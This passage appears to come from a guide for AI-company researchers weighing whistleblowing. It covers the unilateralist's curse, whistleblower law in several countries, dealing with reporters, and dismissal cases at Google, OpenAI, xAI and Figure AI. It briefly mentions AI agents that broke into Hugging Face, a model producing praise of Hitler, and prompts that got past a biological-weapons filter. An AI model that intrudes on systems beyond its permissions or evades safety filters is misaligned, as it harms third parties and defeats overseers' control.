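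In the model, everyone wants the best outcome for the public, and each person's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a person deciding alone wrongly acts about 16% of the time. If five people can each act, the chance that at least one does is about 58%. When the action is good, extra people do no harm, because only one of them needs to recognize that it is good.

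Cutting the risk in the 20-person case from 64% to 5% would require each person's chance of error to fall from 5% to about 0.26%. Nobody can become that accurate by trying harder, but people can demand a stronger case before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger it should be in a simple model where the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as people's errors do. If four people could act, each should do so only when her estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

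A researcher can't put numbers like these on a real disclosure, but she can ask herself why 19 colleagues with the same evidence have kept quiet. If they already have access to the evidence, she can also ask them. Perhaps one of them knows that engineers retrained the model. Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as following existing laws and institutions, holding a vote among the people able to act, or imagining how that vote would go.

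Their example from publishing shows the risk of disclosing technical details. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Whether or not they were right, one magazine's decision to publish ended the secrecy that all those governments had kept.

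### Replies to the curse

The 64% figure depends on the 20 people making independent errors, which colleagues seldom do because they read the same logs, attend the same meetings and often share a view of AI risk. If all 20 always made the same judgment, the chance that someone wrongly publishes would be 5%. If they formed five independent teams of four, and the members of each team always made the same judgment, the chance would be about 23%.

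The colleagues' silence is also less informative if their judgments are correlated. If all 19 own shares in the company and trust the same manager, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion.

The curse can also keep people silent when they should speak, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the mathematics is the same when any member of a group can block an action. If five people have to approve a public warning and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, a justified warning fails 67% of the time. Fear can produce a similar result even when nobody has a veto. If publication would be right but fear of dismissal leaves each of the 20 with only a 5% chance of speaking, there is a 36% chance that nobody speaks. That chance is higher if the same fear affects them all.

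The historical record is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the unilateralist's curse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to the study presumably thought that leaking it was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes better. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites the historical record as a reason to reject their advice.

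*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that deferring to the group can strengthen groups that are already too powerful. The people who stood to gain most from Ellsberg's leak, such as the American public, had no access to the study and so no vote. The public has no vote inside an AI company either, because everyone entitled to see a failed test works for the company. A researcher can correct for this by imagining a wider vote that includes the people a dangerous model would affect.

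The argument works best against particular kinds of disclosure. Publishing a method for getting past a pathogen filter could be an irreversible mistake, so a researcher considering it should give great weight to her colleagues' reluctance. She should give it much less weight if she wants to reveal that a published figure is false. If she were wrong, she would embarrass the company and could lose her job, but the company could correct the mistake by publishing the log. AI companies also discourage disclosure with confidentiality agreements, valuable shares and the threat of dismissal, so the usual bias there is probably towards silence.

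### Why American law seldom protects it

The American whistleblower statutes described earlier protect reports to officials or to people inside the company, not to journalists. Legislators had some reason for this, since officials can investigate an accusation before it damages anyone.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect employees who leak to the media, a federal appeals court held in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as failings in the company's auditing of its financial controls. The auditors argued that a newspaper story can prompt an official investigation, so talking to a reporter should count as giving information to the government. The court rejected that argument.

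The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect researchers at private AI companies from being fired for speaking publicly, because it restrains the government and not private employers. Federal employees have more protection, under a statute that doesn't cover those researchers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court applied that statute and sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off certain flights during a hijacking alert.

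If a researcher reports to the Attorney General and then speaks to a journalist, the law still protects her report. But the company can say that it fired her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and under the California test she could lose if it proves that it would have fired her for that even if she hadn't made the report. The trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

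### The European and British tests

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure if the whistleblower meets the Directive's ordinary conditions and one of these applies:

- She reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, which is normally three months.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
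- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that there is little prospect of it working, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

The Paris researcher in the earlier example wrote to the AI Office on 3 April 2027, and the company plans to release the model on 14 April. On the ordinary timetable, she would have to wait until July before speaking publicly. If the false table concealed that the model helps with biological weapons, she could argue that releasing it would be an imminent danger and speak before the release, but she should probably wait if the table concerned credit card fraud.

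Human rights law can also protect someone who goes to the press. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm from disclosing them. The ruling came more than a decade after he copied the documents.

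Britain's test for wider disclosure, which already applied to the London researcher's reports to foreign regulators, is harder to pass when the disclosure is to a journalist. A tribunal decides whether the disclosure was reasonable by looking at who received it, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, what the employer had done about an earlier report, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence to someone else, such as a customer. The researcher has told her manager and the release is days away, so giving the two figures to an established newspaper might well be reasonable, but posting all 200 prompts on social media would not be. If the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", she doesn't need to have told anyone first, but going public must still be reasonable.

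She should also refuse payment for the story, because a fee or book deal would look like personal gain and she could lose the protection as a result.

### Named or anonymous

A named source is easier to believe because readers can see what job she did and judge whether she would have known what she claims, and other reporters can question her. But her employer then has proof that she spoke. An anonymous source may keep her job for longer, but readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of her, and the company can suggest that she didn't see the test she describes and misunderstood it.

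A researcher should agree on terms with a reporter before she says anything of substance. "On the record" means that the reporter may publish her words and her name. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use her words with a vague description, such as "a current employee". "Off the record" usually means that the reporter can't publish what she says, though some will use it to find the same facts elsewhere. Reporters don't all use these terms in the same way, so it is safer to spell out what each side means. They should also agree on the description, since "a member of the biosecurity testing team" might fit only four people.

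A reporter can promise to leave a researcher's name out of the story, to share it only with an editor, and to read her quotations back to her. A promise of confidentiality has some legal force. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him.

A reporter can't promise a researcher that the company won't identify her as the source. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept. A reporter showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Investigators found that only six people had printed the report, and that of those six only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years. An AI company can search its logs in the same way, and a researcher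 who gives a reporter an original document makes the search much easier.

A reporter also can't promise to defeat a subpoena. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, and no federal statute lets them protect sources. California's protection is stronger. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court stopped Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had leaked its product plans to two websites.

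The source also loses control of the story. The reporter may drop it, delay it until after the release or write mainly about a feud between executives. A careful reporter will ask the company for comment before publishing, so the company may learn about the leak a day or two before the public does. The researcher should therefore see a lawyer and file any report with a regulator before she first speaks to the press.

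### What to leave out

Most of what makes a safety disclosure dangerous isn't needed to make it convincing. In the invented example, the researcher could tell a reporter:

> The company's safety report lists 4 harmful answers out of 200 on its biological weapons test. An internal run in early March produced 12. I asked which model the report describes, and nobody has told me.

This shows readers what may be wrong and an investigator what to request. It still reveals a confidential result, but no prompt, answer or method.

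She should not give the press or the public the 12 harmful answers, even as proof. A reporter can't judge which sentences would help someone build a weapon, and neither can most biologists outside the relevant specialty. The prompts can be dangerous too, because they show which questions got past the filter. Even naming the pathogen could reveal to an attacker where the model is weakest. If the reporter wants confirmation, an independent expert could describe the answers in general terms, though the researcher would need legal advice before showing the answers to anyone.

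Security weaknesses need similar care. Computer security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A researcher can say that a filter fails without explaining how to make it fail, and she can say more once the company has repaired the flaw.

A researcher should rarely name colleagues publicly. The person who reclassified eight answers may have followed an instruction, and a false accusation could lead to a defamation claim. Naming a senior executive who personally approved a false statement is a reasonable exception, if the evidence is good. The researcher should also leave out customers' data and anything that identifies a colleague who spoke to her in confidence.

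### The Right to Warn letter

The thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 wanted AI company staff to be able to do much of this without being punished. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at the company he was warning about. The four who then worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

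*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to commit to four principles. The last and boldest would have protected staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company had one. These limits resemble De George's second and third conditions, except that the anonymous process had to reach regulators and an independent expert organisation as well as the board.

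OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline and safety committee, and no leading company adopted all four principles. Parts of them have since appeared in company policies and in law:

| Principle | What companies and legislators had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for it | OpenAI released most former staff from non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, before the letter. Anthropic's October 2024 framework promised that such clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns |
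| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors. The EU AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Neither provides a route to an independent organisation |
| A culture of open criticism, within the limits of trade secrets | OpenAI lets staff report to authorities without telling the company. Public criticism still depends on each company's tolerance |
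| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information when other routes fail | EU and British law protect this in some cases. US law generally does not protect private-sector staff who do it |

The independent organisation is the most important omission. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 is partly about what one of them told METR, the kind of expert body the letter described. An agreed channel would at least have settled in advance what he could say.

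### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Two years later, a much larger group of current staff signed a milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. Their one request, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

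akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the launch-day list, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

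The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, rather than a pause itself. No company can easily slow down alone without losing ground to competitors, so the staff were asking for something their employers could also want.

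Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". He complained that readers could take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean escaped test models when some signatories mean human extinction. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. Both may be right, since the letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried but doesn't show well how worried they are.

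A joint letter also partly addresses the unilateralist's curse, since hundreds of people have to reach the same conclusion, but they can still be a minority of staff. thezvi relays figures that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed or never read the letter.

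Signing was fairly safe because the letter accused no company of wrongdoing and revealed nothing confidential, and some signatories' own bosses had signed it. California law also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and that protection probably covers a petition to the government. Even so, 267 of the launch-day signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had signed by name, but so had many colleagues, and the public dispute over her dismissal is about the handling of sensitive information.

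A researcher who has found a false safety table in her lab's report can't expect the same reception. If she added "our report says 4 in 200, and our own test found 12" to a letter like this one, she would be accusing her employer and revealing a confidential result. The law on political activity probably wouldn't protect that sentence, and few of her managers would sign the letter.

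## Being dismissed or forced to resign

A researcher who has reported a false safety table may lose her job in a way that doesn't look like a dismissal. The company can abolish her post, investigate her for something else, or make the work so unpleasant that she leaves. If she recognises this early, she can make notes on the day things happen, which are the most useful evidence, and avoid hurriedly signing a document that could do her lasting damage.

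### Losing duties, or the whole job

Suppose a week after the researcher asks about the 4 in 200 figure, her manager moves her from biological weapons tests to user documentation, and she can no longer open the evaluation log. Both changes could be routine, since companies often restrict access after a security scare. She should write down the date, what she lost, who decided it, the reason they gave and whether colleagues lost the same thing. A short email can get the reason in writing: "I can't open the evaluation log. Is this intended, and should I still finish the April run?" She shouldn't borrow a colleague's login, because that would give the company a real reason to dismiss her.

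A reorganisation is harder to question because it may save money. The researcher should note who lost their jobs, who chose them and by what criteria, and whether anyone mentioned the plan before her report. She should also watch the company's job adverts. If her old post reappears two months later under a new title, the company probably never meant to abolish it.

Her manager may then offer severance pay in exchange for silence and ask her to sign that afternoon. She should take the document away and show it to a lawyer. In California, the company must pay her earned wages on the day it dismisses her, and it can't make her sign away claims to receive those wages. She should be equally careful with a resignation letter that someone else drafted, or an exit form that gives "personal reasons" for her departure. The company could later use either as evidence that she left by choice.

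### Timnit Gebru's conditional resignation

If a researcher writes "Correct the table or I will leave", the company may treat this as a resignation and accept it. Google says it did so with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team and had written a paper on the risks of large language models with colleagues and academics. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she said, she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing diversity documents because the documents achieved nothing.

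On 2 December a manager replied that Google couldn't meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation. Google ended her employment immediately because the email to colleagues was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company. Google reviewed the affair and changed some procedures, but it didn't publish its findings.

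The emails are better evidence than either side's summary of them. Gebru had offered to leave on a later date to be agreed, but Google ended her job at once because of a different email. That looks more like a dismissal than a resignation, but a dismissal wouldn't automatically have been unlawful. A paper about the risks of a lawful technology doesn't report a violation of law, and as a manager she probably fell outside the labour law that protects employees who act together. Her complaints about discrimination had a better chance of protection under civil rights law. She is not known to have sued.

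A researcher who wants to set conditions should add to her message: "This is not a resignation. I will give formal notice if I decide to leave." If the company treats the message as a resignation anyway, she should reply the same day that she hasn't resigned and is available for work.

### Investigations into something else

A company can also investigate a researcher for something other than her report. She should ask for the allegations in writing and note when the alleged conduct took place and when the company learned of it. She should see a lawyer before the interview. Refusing to attend is risky, because an at-will employer can usually dismiss her for it. If the investigator asks her to sign a summary of the interview, she should correct any errors first. In Britain she may bring a colleague or a union official to a disciplinary hearing.

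Google investigated Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, after Mitchell criticised Gebru's departure. In January 2021 it locked her account, saying the account had sent thousands of files to outside addresses. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February for what it called multiple violations of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity.

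Google's account and Mitchell's could both be true, since someone can break a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination. Google never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how sensitive the files were. If Mitchell had sued, a court would have wanted to know how Google treated other employees who sent themselves files.

Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo at OpenAI calling the company's defences against theft by foreign governments "egregiously insufficient". He shared it with some directors after a security incident, and he says human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over a different document, a set of ideas on safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and that OpenAI objected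 to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

He also says OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". If a court believed Aschenbrenner, what OpenAI told him would be unusually direct evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. He would still have needed a law that protected the memo, and in 2024 weak security against spies was not clearly illegal. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, so a similar memo today might report a violation.

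### When a resignation counts as a dismissal

An employee who resigns usually can't claim that the company dismissed her. The exception is constructive dismissal, a resignation that the law treats as a dismissal because the employer made staying intolerable or broke the contract. American courts call it "constructive discharge".

The leading American case is *Pennsylvania State Police v. Suders* (2004). Nancy Suders, a police communications operator, alleged that her supervisors had sexually harassed her for months and repeatedly told her she had failed a computer-skills exam. She found her exams in a drawer, concluded that nobody had sent them for marking, and took them. The supervisors handcuffed her and questioned her about the theft, and she resigned. The Supreme Court held that a resignation counts as a dismissal when conditions become so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's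 position would have felt compelled to resign.

California sets a similar test but also requires that the employer intentionally created or knowingly permitted the intolerable conditions, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994). Turner had complained for years that colleagues were breaking the law. He resigned after a poor performance review and lost his case. The court held that neither a poor review nor merely working at a company where other people break the law is normally intolerable. It also held that constructive discharge only turns the resignation into a dismissal, and the employee still has to prove that the dismissal was unlawful.

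A researcher whom the company has merely overruled would therefore usually fail to show that she was forced to resign. Suppose the company tells her that the 4 in 200 figure will stay in the table, and she resigns in protest. Her pay, title and duties haven't changed, nobody has threatened her, and a reasonable colleague could disagree strongly and keep working. An admirable reason for leaving doesn't help her meet the test. She would have a much better case if her manager had threatened to fire her unless she signed a false statement to a regulator. She might also succeed if the company had taken away all her work, told colleagues not to speak to her and ignored her complaints about it for months.

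Before resigning, she should describe the conditions in writing to someone senior and ask the company to fix them. This gives the company a fair chance to do so. If it does nothing, she can prove that it knew about them.

A researcher who is forced to resign needs to know when her time to complain starts running. In *Green v. Brennan* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that it runs from the day the employee gives notice, not from the employer's last discriminatory act or the employee's last day at work. Marvin Green, a postmaster, had accused the US Postal Service of racial discrimination. The Postal Service then accused him of delaying the mail, and on 16 December 2009 he signed an agreement to retire or take a lower-paid job in another state. He submitted his resignation on 9 February 2010 and contacted an equality official on 22 March, 41 days after resigning but 96 days after signing the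 agreement. The limit was 45 days. The Court left a lower court to decide whether Green had already given notice by signing the agreement.

The case concerned discrimination, but it is the safest guide to other federal deadlines. If a researcher gives notice on 1 May and leaves on 31 May, she should assume that the 180 days for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint run from her notice and end on 28 October, not 27 November. California generally counts from the day the job ends, which gives her more time.

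### The British test

Under British law, a resignation counts as constructive dismissal only if the employer committed a serious breach of contract. In *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1978), an employee resigned because he was short of money and his employer wouldn't advance his holiday pay. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't constructive dismissal because the contract didn't require the employer to pay in advance, however unhelpful the refusal was.

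The breach can be of an unwritten term, such as the duty in every British employment contract not to destroy or seriously damage the trust between employer and employee without good reason. To rely on the breach, the employee must resign because of it and must not wait too long, or a tribunal may decide that she has accepted it. A researcher who needs a few weeks to decide should tell her employer in writing that she is working under protest. If her protected disclosure was the main reason for the breach, her resignation counts as an automatically unfair dismissal.

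The British test is easier to meet for someone whose employer has overruled their professional judgement, but only if the employer's conduct was serious enough. Paul Buckland, a professor at Bournemouth University, failed many students in a resit exam. After the exam board confirmed his marks, a colleague had the papers re-marked without his agreement, and some marks went up. An internal inquiry vindicated him, but he resigned anyway. In *Buckland v Bournemouth University* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that the re-marking was an affront to his integrity, and that the university couldn't undo a serious breach by apologising or putting things right later.

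In London, a researcher could rely on that case if a manager secretly rescored eight of her answers and told colleagues she had been incompetent. She would probably lose if the manager had instead discussed a stricter scoring rule with her and adopted it over her objection.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He joined after the company released a video of a robot handing an apple to a man who had asked for food, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Figure fired him on 2 September 2025, and he sued in federal court in California on 21 November. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that executives had dismissed several of his concerns because they wanted to bring a robot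 to market quickly.

A former Figure AI engineer alleges that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He had also presented a safety plan to two potential investors and warned executives not to cut it back. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture* reports his allegation that the plan helped to secure the investment and that the company then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. He says Figure dismissed him days after he complained about safety to its chief executive and chief engineer.

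The investor allegation could be the most serious part of the case, but that depends on what executives intended. A company can lawfully change a plan after showing it to investors. But if executives had already decided to drop the plan when they used it to raise money, they may have misled the investors.

Gruendel alleges that Figure blamed his dismissal on a vague "change in business direction". A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had "terminated" him "for poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. If Gruendel is right about the first explanation, the inconsistency will help him, because courts often treat shifting reasons as a sign that the employer is hiding the real one. His July performance review may matter as much, because a manager wrote it weeks before the final complaint.

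Figure can also quote a LinkedIn post from 30 June, in which Gruendel wrote that the company's approach "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". But the post was mainly about a battery, and employees seldom criticise their own products on LinkedIn, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about the robots.

The law firm DDG notes that he relies partly on California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. No court is known to have ruled on his claims.

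### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

Outsiders can tell very little about the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her reply that the allegation "is absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

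Sayidali and colleagues say Beiermeister was dismissed within weeks of her objections and write that "almost no one can prove" it was retaliation. That is true of anyone outside the company. Beiermeister is not known to have sued, but she could learn more by doing so, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. The most useful records would show when the male colleague complained, whether he did so on his own initiative, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints. It would support the company if he complained before she objected to the product, and it would support her if a manager went looking for complaints after she objected. OpenAI may have a decent reason to keep these records private, since they concern the colleague too.

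### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of a dismissal at a leading AI company, but only his side of it. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in a California state court on 9 June, describes an early xAI engineer who slept at the office for his first four months and was promoted in December 2024. Kim alleges that from then on he repeatedly complained to others and to his new manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, that Grok lacked safeguards, and warned that it might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In June 2025 he began studying its racial and political bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.

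In July, after Grok praised Hitler, Kim moved to the safety team full time. He says he had already warned Ba that the model was biased. He disputes xAI's explanation that outdated code caused the episode, and instead blames clumsy instructions meant to correct the model's supposed bias. In August he sent the legal department a report on discrimination, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk, who he says doubted that Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Kim and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for the following week.

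Ba dismissed Kim on the Monday evening. Kim alleges that Ba said the safety project was "not working out" and that they should "go our separate ways". Kim phoned Hendrycks from the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba told Kim to end the call, and a human resources representative took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. Hendrycks called Kim that night and said he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

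If Hendrycks confirms this, he will be an unusually good witness, because he advised the company and objected immediately. xAI's lawyers will probably question his independence. He founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the center named Kim its president the week before Kim sued. That connection can't explain what Hendrycks said in September 2025, but it might affect how he remembers it.

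The company can also argue that Kim had complained for nine months without losing his job, that it had let him move to safety work, and that, by Kim's own account, Musk wanted proper testing. Kim answers that Ba defied Musk's instructions. An employer is also generally responsible for a manager who dismisses someone on its behalf. xAI might also quote Kim's post of 3 October 2025. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces its cheerful opening, "September was my last month at xAI!" People looking for work often write like this about jobs they have lost, so the post shouldn't count for much.

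He may find it hardest to connect his warnings to a law. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so he relies on older statutes. One is a California provision that nobody "should" suffer discrimination through AI, which reads more like a principle than a ban. Another is a federal law against giving weapons instructions to someone known to intend violence, but a company seldom knows what a chatbot's user intends. His claim that xAI misled consumers about Grok's safety and fairness looks more promising. He has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke one of these laws, not that it actually did.

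Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. In California, a company may breach its contract by firing someone to avoid paying what they have already earned, but this is harder to argue for unvested shares. The next vesting date is still worth noting, because a dismissal a week before it can help to show motive.

xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Reuters when Kim sued, and no later answer or ruling is known. Ba left in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, so xAI may need help from a former executive to explain why it dismissed Kim.

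### Telling retaliation from coincidence

These disputes differ most in what someone outside the company could check:

| Person | Time from last known concern | Employer's account | Main evidence for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | One day after her email to colleagues | She resigned | Emails that both sides accept |
| Mitchell | About two and a half months after Gebru left | She took confidential files | Her public objections |
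| Aschenbrenner | Months | He leaked a document | A remark he attributes to OpenAI |
| Gruendel | Days | Poor performance | An apparently different earlier reason |
| Beiermeister | Weeks | She discriminated against a colleague | Timing |
| Kim | Three days after he briefed Musk | No public account | A named witness and a written report |

A dismissal soon after a report is the easiest evidence of retaliation to find, and people tend to overrate it. Suppose a company dismisses 10% of its staff a year, spread evenly. Each employee then has about a 0.9% chance of being dismissed in any 30 days. If 200 employees report concerns, about two will be dismissed within a month by coincidence.

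Timing is even weaker evidence for safety staff, because raising concerns is their job. A researcher who reports a problem every month will have made a recent report whenever the company dismisses her. The three-day gap in Kim's case is less striking because he had been complaining since December 2024. The planned demonstration and Ba's changing reasons are stronger evidence for him, if Hendrycks confirms them.

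A court will therefore look at what the company was doing before the report. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a school district transferred an employee soon after she sued it, but it had been considering the transfer before it knew about the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that going ahead with an existing plan is not evidence of retaliation. In the invented example, the researcher first asked about the table on 23 March, so a redundancy list dated 20 March with her name on it would badly damage her case. The same list would help her if a manager had added her name on 4 April.

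Courts also compare how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. If three engineers emailed themselves test results and only the one who had written to the Attorney General lost her job, the company will struggle to show that the emails were the reason.

### Dismissing someone who was right

A true concern doesn't excuse unrelated misconduct. Suppose the researcher is right about the table, but she has also sent all 200 biological weapons prompts to a friend who doesn't work in the field. A responsible company might dismiss anyone who did that. If it kept her because it feared a lawsuit, its other staff could reasonably conclude that anyone who makes a report can break any rule. Under the California test, the company can win by showing clearly that it would have dismissed her for sending the prompts even if she had made no report.

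A researcher's claim is harder to win when the company objects to how she raised the concern. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), an internal auditor in London told the bank's head of legal that a standard agreement didn't protect the bank properly. The head of legal took this as an attack on her competence and said she could no longer work with the auditor, whom the bank then dismissed. The auditor had made protected disclosures, but the Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had dismissed her for questioning a colleague's professional awareness, not for what she had disclosed. Her claim that she was dismissed for whistleblowing therefore failed, although she won a separate claim for ordinary unfair dismissal.

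That result is uncomfortable because it is hard to tell someone her work is wrong without implying something about her competence. The Court of Appeal warned tribunals to examine such explanations closely. A researcher can reduce the risk by criticising the table without mentioning the person who made it. The company has less to object to in "These eight answers changed from harmful to harmless without a recorded reason" than in "You don't understand scoring".

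Misconduct that the company discovers after the dismissal can also reduce her compensation. Christine McKennon copied confidential financial documents because she feared that her employer, a newspaper publisher, would dismiss her for her age. The publisher did dismiss her, and learned about the copying only when its lawyers questioned her in her lawsuit. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that she could still sue, since the publisher couldn't have dismissed her for something it didn't know about. But if the publisher proved it would have dismissed her for the copying, she generally couldn't get her job back, and her back pay would stop on the day it found out. Under that rule, a researcher earning $400,000 a year who spent two years out of work would recover $200,000 in lost salary instead of $800,000 if the company discovered six months after dismissing her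 that she had copied its files.

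## Resigning by choice

Suppose the researcher in the invented example still has her job and her duties, but the company has told her that the figure of 4 harmful answers in 200 will stay in the table. Resigning in protest would probably not count as a dismissal, so she would give up her job without gaining a legal claim. If she still wants to resign, she should first work out what she could achieve by staying and what the company might ask her to sign when she leaves.

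### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people persist with voice for longer. The possibility of exit gives voice some of its force, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

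A researcher who resigns can no longer open the evaluation log, attend the next release meeting or see whether the next safety report has the same fault. Her knowledge will also date quickly, because within months the company may replace the model she tested. SB 53's internal channel and its ban on retaliation are for employees, so she should make any report that relies on them before she gives notice.

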